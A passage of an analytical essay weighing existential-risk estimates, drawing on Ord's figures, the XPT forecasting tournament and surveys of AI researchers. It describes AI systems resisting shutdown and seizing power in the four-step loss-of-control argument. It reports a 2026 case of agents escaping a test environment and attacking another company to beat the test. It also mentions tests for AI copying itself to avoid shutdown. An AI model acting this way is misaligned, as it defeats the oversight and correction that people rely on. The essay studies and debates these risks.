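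The way the organisers asked about pathogens may explain part of the gap. Forecasters who had spent weeks arguing about nuclear war gave only one answer on pathogens, without hearing from a team. They may also have known little about what the most dangerous research could make possible, if they were as reluctant to discuss it as the funders were. This could have made the estimates too low, but nobody has shown that more discussion would have raised them, and discussion did little to change the forecasts on other hazards.

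The opposite explanation is that the nuclear estimates are too high. The experts' estimate, 0.55%, was even higher than the superforecasters' and more than five times Ord's. One reader of the full report, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, thought the forecasters had weighed the right considerations about nuclear war but still set the probability too high. The superforecasters' nuclear estimate would have to be more than seven times too high for a corrected figure to fall below their low estimate for engineered pathogens.

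### Unforeseen risks and orders of magnitude

Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance to "unforeseen" human-caused risks, the same as for engineered pandemics, and a 1 in 50 chance to "other" human-caused risks. Aird explains in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that these other risks include nanotechnology, dystopian scenarios, radical scientific experiments, aliens, and microbes brought back from other planets. Together the two categories make up more than a quarter of the sum of Ord's estimates, and each is at least 20 times his figure for nuclear war.

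Leaving out dangers that nobody has identified would amount to giving them a probability of zero. A list of existential risks drawn up in 1930 would probably have omitted nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people had found many of the known threats in the last hundred years, and that he saw no particular sign that they were running out of threats to find. That supports some allowance for unknown risks, but it does not show that 1 in 30 is the right figure.

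The superforecasters may have made a similar allowance. Their median estimates for the named causes of extinction add up to about 0.47%, but their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 1%. This is only weak evidence, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. Some participants at the 2008 conference asked for the list to include unknown threats, totalitarian world government and climate disasters.

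Ord's estimates for individual risks add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 17.8%, because the sum double-counts futures in which more than one occurs. He rounds the total to 1 in 6. That figure assumes that humanity will take serious action against the risks. He thinks the total is about twice as high if humanity carries on as usual.

Ord warns that his estimates are meant to show the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". The risk could therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 30% for AI, 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics, and 0.03% to 0.3% for nuclear war. The ranges for AI and engineered pandemics overlap, so his figures only weakly support ranking AI higher. They more strongly support ranking engineered pandemics above nuclear war, since those ranges don't overlap, but the superforecasters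 disagree with that ranking.

Aird was surprised that Ord claimed even this much precision. For example, Ord gets his 10% figure for AI by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Replacing the 20% with 2% would lower the result to 1%, and neither number comes from a record of past cases. Aird also found it unclear whether the entry for "unaligned AI" covers people who deliberately misuse AI systems that follow their instructions. If it doesn't, Ord's estimate for all existential risks from AI might be higher.

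### Which risks have risen since 2020?

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed four of his estimates. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. He gave no new probabilities because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed enough to alter the rounded figures.

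Climate risk had fallen mainly because the worst cases looked less likely. Emissions were heading well below the highest scenario scientists use. Climate scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

Nuclear risk had risen because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had increased tension between nuclear powers, and because the main treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026. Ord expected stockpiles to start growing again. He had kept his estimate low partly because nobody knew of a scientific pathway from all-out war to extinction with the arsenals of 2020, and that might not hold for larger ones. Funding for work on arms reduction had also collapsed after the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of it, withdrew.

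Covid-19 gave Ord reasons to be both more and less worried about pandemics. Health institutions performed worse than he had expected and governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, but scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years. He also worried that AI language models could help more people make dangerous pathogens.

Ord thought competition between the largest technology companies had increased the risk from AI and new government interest had reduced it. The shift from game-playing systems to language models had mixed effects. Language models learn a great deal about human values from what people have written, and they do not pursue goals by nature, though he expected developers to build powerful agents out of them.

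### Few participants changed their minds

The two sides in the XPT argued for four months, with prizes for persuading others, but Karger et al. (2023) reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" in *Forecasting existential risks*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope had been that expert knowledge and forecasting skill would combine to produce a consensus.

Former participants offered some practical explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. One recalled that teammates' feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the details. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex questions and had wanted to arrange calls. A reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which must have left some superforecasters with few experts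 to argue with.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation: people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run.

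*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), describes a later project that gave 22 people a better chance to resolve their disagreement about AI. Some put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at around 25%, and others at around 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject but barely changed their estimates, although Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, thought that by the end they really understood one another's arguments.

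## How far can the experts' numbers be trusted?

Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show who was right. Suppose someone in 2022 found the experts' 3% for extinction from AI and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally credible. If humanity is still here in 2100, that person's confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to 50.7%, because both groups thought survival was very likely. If humanity has died out, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. A few months before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes slowly and few short-term events indicate how the long term will turn out. Readers therefore have to judge the numbers by who produced them, how those people reasoned and how well they predict other things.

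### Who becomes an expert

People often study a risk because it already worries them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, describes how this self-selection could inflate estimates for AI. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who believe the same. In the smaller field of AI safety, giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters have a milder bias, since worry about AI may lead people to take up forecasting.

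The XPT's experts fit this description, since many had attended effective altruism meetups. But attendance doesn't show that they were wrong or how large the bias is. Some may have gone because they had already studied the risks and found them serious. The superforecasters had far fewer ties to the movement and still put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%.

The high dropout rate among experts may have worsened the selection bias. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that a months-long forecasting tournament is a normal hobby for a superforecaster but a strange commitment for an academic. The experts who joined and stayed may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that humanity could soon die out. The commenter suggested testing this by running a similar tournament with academics from unrelated fields.

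Outsiders can also underestimate a risk because they have never looked into it. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI, wrote that many others in the XPT dismissed recent progress as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. But he also noticed no one with substantial machine learning expertise, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met. Scott Alexander, who quotes this account at length on Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He thought the tournament was well designed, but after reading McCluskey's description of the arguments he lowered his estimate only to 20–25%.

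Good forecasters don't all give low estimates either. Another reader of the announcement noted that several of the most successful entrants in Alexander's 2023 forecasting contest, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, thought AI more dangerous than the average superforecaster did. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that sharing their views might have made him more likely to notice the pattern.

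### No precedent, theory or track record

Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the numbers even if the forecasters were unbiased. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, but they argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for insurance. To estimate the risk from AI, people have tried comparing it with the extinction of other animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

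Astronomers have a usable theory for estimating the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can work out how often larger ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which depends on much shakier assumptions and doesn't address whether people could control such a system.

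So the estimates rest on judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations, they found speculation instead of models. For example, forecasters suggested that an AI might wipe us out by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster, or that it might leave us alone and look for resources in space.

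A good record on other questions doesn't settle whom to believe, because it hardly tests forecasts of very low probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She exaggerates every rarer risk, sometimes by orders of magnitude. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred is that rare, and her score on those events suffers only slightly. Under the standard logarithmic scoring rule, the number of forecasts needed to detect her mistake grows as 1/*ε*⁴, where *ε* is her minimum figure. For a minimum of 1%, that is on the order of 100 million forecasts.

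This calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than the XPT's 172 questions.

Under logarithmic scoring, anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, and even a low nonzero forecast can be penalized severely. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that unsure forecasters have a reason to choose the high end of their range. But a figure that looks high may be correct. Someone who is 90% sure that a risk is 0.01%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%, should put the overall probability at about 1%, the average of the two figures weighted by how likely she thinks each is. That is a hundred times the figure she considers most likely.

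*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a more general reply, using the example of the *Challenger* space shuttle. The engineers who warned NASA about it had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements, and they can't avoid this by doing nothing, since that is also a choice.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object to governments using these particular probabilities to restrict people's freedom, and they argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay replied that if the risk is so hard to estimate, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, but reasonably asked why they shouldn't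 also have to be helpful if the risk is high. The essay's good reasons for not treating 3% like an accident statistic are equally good reasons for not treating the risk as zero.

Another reader argued that interpreting any of the figures requires knowing what human action the forecaster assumed. An asteroid forecast can give the risk if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid, but an AI forecast can't leave out human action, because people build AI, and making it do what its users want is part of making a product that sells. Two forecasters who give different figures for AI may simply be assuming different amounts of safety work.

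### Does a frightening claim deserve at least 1%?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has written a series of blog posts called "Exaggerating the risks", which began with Ord's estimate for climate change. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he argues more generally that claims of very high existential risk this century are implausible to begin with, and that nobody has provided enough evidence to overcome that. He objects to the reply that such claims deserve at least a small probability, such as 1%, and that 1% is enough to justify action when so much is at stake.

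Thorstad points out that anyone can invent frightening possibilities, such as a dictator named Carol who will torture all living beings for a very long time. People could make countless claims like this about the distant future, and most of them exclude one another. The probabilities of mutually exclusive claims can't add up to more than 100%, so most of these claims must be very unlikely. A bold claim with no evidence should therefore start with a probability close to zero.

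The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works. He also thinks the Carol story is far less credible than the hypothesis they were discussing, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Some versions of that hypothesis require the risk per century to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more and stay that low for a million years. Thorstad's argument is strong against such a claim, because each of its many parts could be false.

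Thorstad's argument that countless possibilities must share 100% is weaker against the simple claim that humanity might not survive until 2100. There are only two possibilities here, so neither has to be close to zero. Thorstad still needs his other premise, that the evidence for a high risk is poor, and that has to be examined one hazard at a time.

### The first 38 answers

The 38 XPT questions with known answers by mid-2025 were about AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how well the participants forecast the answers.

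Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to AI's actual results on three standard tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
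| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

They made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

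In all of these cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore be due to a general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of AI.

Overall, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. These results don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts because earlier research found them more accurate. The forecasters also did especially badly on AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended forecasting instead of extinction. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly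 the difference between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These simple methods did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Neither method helps to estimate the risk of extinction. Assuming that nothing will change, for example, would put the risk at zero every year, even just before an extinction.

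Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one in the top sixth. Weak evidence suggests the median was slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend. Medians help when some people guess too high and others too low, but they can't correct a mistake that most people share, as the results on AI show.

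The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views about long-run risks, and found correlations close to zero for every risk. This weakens any defence of the high or low estimates that relies on short-term accuracy. But 38 questions over three years is a small test, and a relationship could still appear. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

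The surprises on AI suggest that the 2022 risk estimates may be too low, but they don't show by how much. Most participants already expected human-level AI by 2100. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the organisers asked superforecasters to assume it would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Their estimates were low mostly because they believed humanity would survive such systems, and AI's performance in a mathematics competition doesn't test that belief.

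Forecasts for named hazards may also be too low because they leave out dangers nobody has thought of, so Ord added a separate allowance for them.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Some very low estimates, especially for natural hazards and physics experiments, come from calculations. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a formula that allows for mistakes in the argument behind them. Call the catastrophe X. Then:

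P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "if". A safety report gives only the first of these probabilities, the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound.

For Bostrom's example of a 1 in a billion estimate, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if there is one, the formula gives:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1 in a million

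If the report had calculated 1 in a trillion instead, the total would hardly change.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny given to the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives are at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

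Physicists have made mistakes about existential risk too. Before the American particle accelerator RHIC began operating, they calculated that the chance of it creating a form of matter able to consume the Earth was less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being wrong. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument didn't account for the anthropic shadow. Their corrected estimate was still reassuring, at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

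*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The overall risk could be that low only if the chance of a mistake in the argument, multiplied by the risk if there is one, were also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and no human argument is that reliable.

If an estimate of 1 in a billion is wrong, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower, so the possibility of error matters even if mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid actions such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that dropping one won't destroy the world. When there is no plausible way for an action to cause a disaster, not acting seems just as likely to cause one, so the two possibilities cancel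 out.

A second, independent argument can reduce the problem, because both would have to fail. For natural hazards, humanity's long survival is independent evidence that the risk is low. Ord puts the risk from exploding stars at 1 in a billion per century. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the astronomy was badly wrong, and the true risk in that case were 1 in 870, the highest that our survival record allows, the total would be about 1 in 870,000. That is over a thousand times Ord's figure, but still far smaller than any of the estimates for AI.

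The correction barely changes a high estimate if the chance of a mistake is small. Ord and colleagues suggest it might turn 10% into 10.001%. But estimates based on judgement have a large chance of being mistaken. A superforecaster who gives 0.38% for AI, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the experts' 3% is right, should raise the estimate to 0.64%. An expert who gives the superforecasters' figure the same 10% chance should lower theirs only from 3% to 2.7%. Forecasters who have already allowed for being wrong shouldn't do so again. The same reasoning counts against near-certainty of disaster. Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of survival, which is smaller than the chance that his argument is mistaken.

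### What the numbers can be used for

The estimates are better as a rough ranking of risks than as measures of how large each risk is. General pessimism would inflate all of a person's estimates but not necessarily change their order. A particular worry about AI could change the order, and many of the XPT's experts may have had one. But the superforecasters, who had far fewer ties to effective altruism, also ranked AI first for extinction. The low rank of natural hazards is the most secure part of the ranking because it also rests on humanity's survival record and on counts of asteroids. It is still unclear whether nuclear war or engineered pandemics should rank higher.

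It is a mistake to quote 3% or 1 in 6 as a measurement. People also disagree about what such figures mean. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would have required a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label.

A government can still use the estimates by checking whether it would make the same decision if the risk were 0.4% or 10%. If so, the dispute between experts and superforecasters doesn't matter for that decision. If not, officials have to examine the arguments about the particular hazard, because the forecasters' records so far don't show which group's median to choose.

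## Why do most rankings put AI first?

An AI system with goals of its own could keep acting against the survivors of a disaster and stop them from recovering, which no other hazard could do. A virus doesn't seek out uninfected people, and a nuclear war ends when the weapons run out. This helps to explain why the XPT's superforecasters thought nuclear war more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI more likely to kill everyone.

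The usual argument has four steps.

1. People build AI systems that outperform humans at most tasks and can make and carry out plans.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. They gain enough power to resist correction.
4. Humanity never regains control.

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding results rather than writing in goals line by line, so a system may learn to do something that earned rewards in training but isn't what they wanted. Such a system could be dangerous even without any hostility to people, because more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch it off would usually help it achieve its goal, whatever that is. Teams in the XPT, whose arguments Hadshar summarises, suggested that an AI might act early to prevent a shutdown, or use up resources that people need to live. Others replied that AI safety research is growing and that AI systems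 may help with it.

### Multiplying the links

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated probabilities for a similar chain for the years to 2070. The first four figures in the table below are Carlsmith's estimates as listed by Hadshar, and the last follows from his 5% estimate for the whole chain. Each percentage in the table assumes that the links above it hold.

| Link | Estimate | Whole chain if this link were certain |
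|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.7% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 6.3% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.5% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 7.7% |
| The result is a permanent catastrophe | 37% | 13.5% |

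Halving any one estimate halves the total to 2.5%. Halving all five lowers it to 0.16%, and raising all five to 90% raises it to 59%. Moderate disagreements about each link can therefore produce a very large disagreement about the total. The XPT's AI specialists put the probability of extinction about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. A gap of roughly that size would result if the superforecasters thought each of five links was about two thirds as likely as the specialists did.

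Each estimate in the chain has to take the earlier steps as given. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage while seeking power, we would know that controlling them was hard, and a permanent loss of control would look more likely than it does now. People who forget this will multiply numbers that are too low. The chain also covers only one route to disaster, and other routes add to the total. But splitting an argument into steps can make it look more rigorous than it is, because the estimate for each step is still a guess.

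### What has changed since 2024

In his February 2024 talk, Ord pointed out that language models are not inherently agents, so the scenario in his book did not directly apply to them. Agent products have since made this point outdated. In 2026 people use AI agents to contact suppliers, negotiate contracts, answer emails and make sales calls, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), though the agents still make mistakes.

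Ord also thought that language models might level off near human ability, because they learn from what humans have written. Going further might require a new kind of training, and progress might then be slower. But AI systems have now answered mathematical questions that had been open for decades, so they don't seem to have levelled off in mathematics.

Language models learn about human values from what people write, but Ord said the remaining challenge was to make them care about those values. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company, mainly to find out how the test worked and beat it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. This is evidence that capable systems can pursue goals nobody intended and break through limits to reach them, but it is much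 weaker evidence about whether people could lose control permanently.

How much power AI systems gain depends partly on how much people give them. Some XPT participants expected people to keep AI out of critical systems because of the danger, while others expected them to hand over control because doing so would be much more efficient. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the L.A. Times that people increasingly delegate even decisions about whom to kill in war to AI.

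### Misuse and concentrated power

An AI system that does exactly what it is told can also cause a catastrophe if the wrong person gives the orders. It could help a small group make weapons that would otherwise require many specialists, or seize power and keep it. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey. If AI systems did those jobs, a regime might not need anyone's cooperation and might last indefinitely. Making AI more obedient would not prevent such misuse and might make it easier.

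Experts who look only a few years ahead often put these dangers first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 26.8% of them named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, 23.5% named the centralisation of power, and 21.6% named dangerous capabilities in AI systems.

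The same experts judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Five risks, including weapons and the centralisation of power, stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed practical safeguards. But an event could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. A single bad hurricane can cost that much, so these percentages can't be compared with estimates of extinction.

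Cybernews, a technology news site, got a similar ranking when it polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% thought malicious use would be the main danger over the next ten years, 28.2% chose economic and political effects such as concentrated power, and fewer chose misaligned AI. The poll was small, but its result is compatible with the long-run rankings, because people can misuse current systems, whereas a permanent loss of control would probably require more capable ones.

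### What AI researchers think

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. According to its *FAQ*, the first survey, from 2016, was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. The median researcher put a 5% chance on high-level machine intelligence having an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The latest survey defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

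In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some of the researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

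AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. The doubling probably exaggerates how far opinion moved. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. Across the three versions of the question in the latest survey, 51% did.

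Over the same period, researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner. The date by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. But these dates depend heavily on the question. When asked when machines could take over every occupation, researchers in the latest survey gave a date of 2098. The gap was even larger in 2023, at 69 years. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person should also be able to do every job, so it is hard to see why the dates are so far apart.

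Wording also affects the answers about extinction, though by less. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of researchers gave more than a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, depending on how the question was worded, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. When they instead divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, 38% gave at least 10% to the worst. The median answer was 5% both when the question covered only the next 100 years and when it had no time limit. The researchers may have expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the time limit.

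Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey are slanted, and he declined to take part after reading them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some asked people to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. That is a fair objection to using answers based on this assumption as an overall forecast, but asking about an assumed future is a normal way to examine one step in a sequence of events.

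The results also depend on who answers. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It found the researchers through papers at six leading academic venues. The companies with the most advanced models now publish less at these venues, so their staff are probably underrepresented. The effect can be large in a much more self-selected group. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a close variant of the extinction question, and their median answer was about 50%.

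Some people inside the companies give high estimates too. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, with no date given, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about half. Nanda and Irving gave their figures in interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which says its sample is not representative. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. These people know the technology well, but self-selection may inflate their estimates, and they may have an interest in making their employers' products sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind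 encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the 22-person project on AI that Karger described. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

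The sceptics' median estimate for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. So the 250-fold difference between their initial risk estimates must have come mostly from disagreement about what would happen after that. If that difference were spread evenly over the last four links in Carlsmith's chain, the sceptics would have thought each link about a quarter as likely as the concerned group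 did.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about how long it would take AI to go far beyond human ability in every relevant domain, and about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction. The sceptics also thought that killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and they were more confident that society would respond well. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived, and saw little hope for a species that shares its planet with something much more intelligent. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, such as the argument that AI could cause extinction.

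Much of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. But if the danger is four centuries away, people would have much longer to learn how to control these systems.

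The institute asked both groups to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The expected change is small partly because it takes into account how likely people think each answer is. Someone may be ready to change their mind if a surprising event happens, but still expect to learn little by waiting for it because they think it very unlikely.

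Many of the sceptics still considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### The case for a lower estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, while firms, courts and regulators adapt and people remain in charge. Many researchers already seem to think about AI this way. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers mostly worried about who was using today's systems and what harm might follow. Only 3% raised existential risk in answer to an open question, though a larger group worried about controlling future AI. This does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, because someone can consider a 10% risk of extinction plausible and still mention a more immediate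 problem first.

Slow adoption would give people time to find and correct mistakes. It offers less protection against a system that becomes dangerous inside the company developing it, before customers use it. How likely that is depends largely on how fast AI can improve AI.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician, suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation builds a better successor in less time than the last. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build its successor, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + ..., never exceeds 24 months, so many generations could follow within two years. But if each generation finds its task harder and takes 10% longer than the one before, progress slows even though machines are doing all the work.

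Current evidence doesn't settle which of these is closer to the truth. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, can propose and test changes to itself without human approval for each one, including changes that make it better at changing itself. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that such results do not by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. A shortage of chips or electricity, or experiments that take time, could also limit how much research speeds up.

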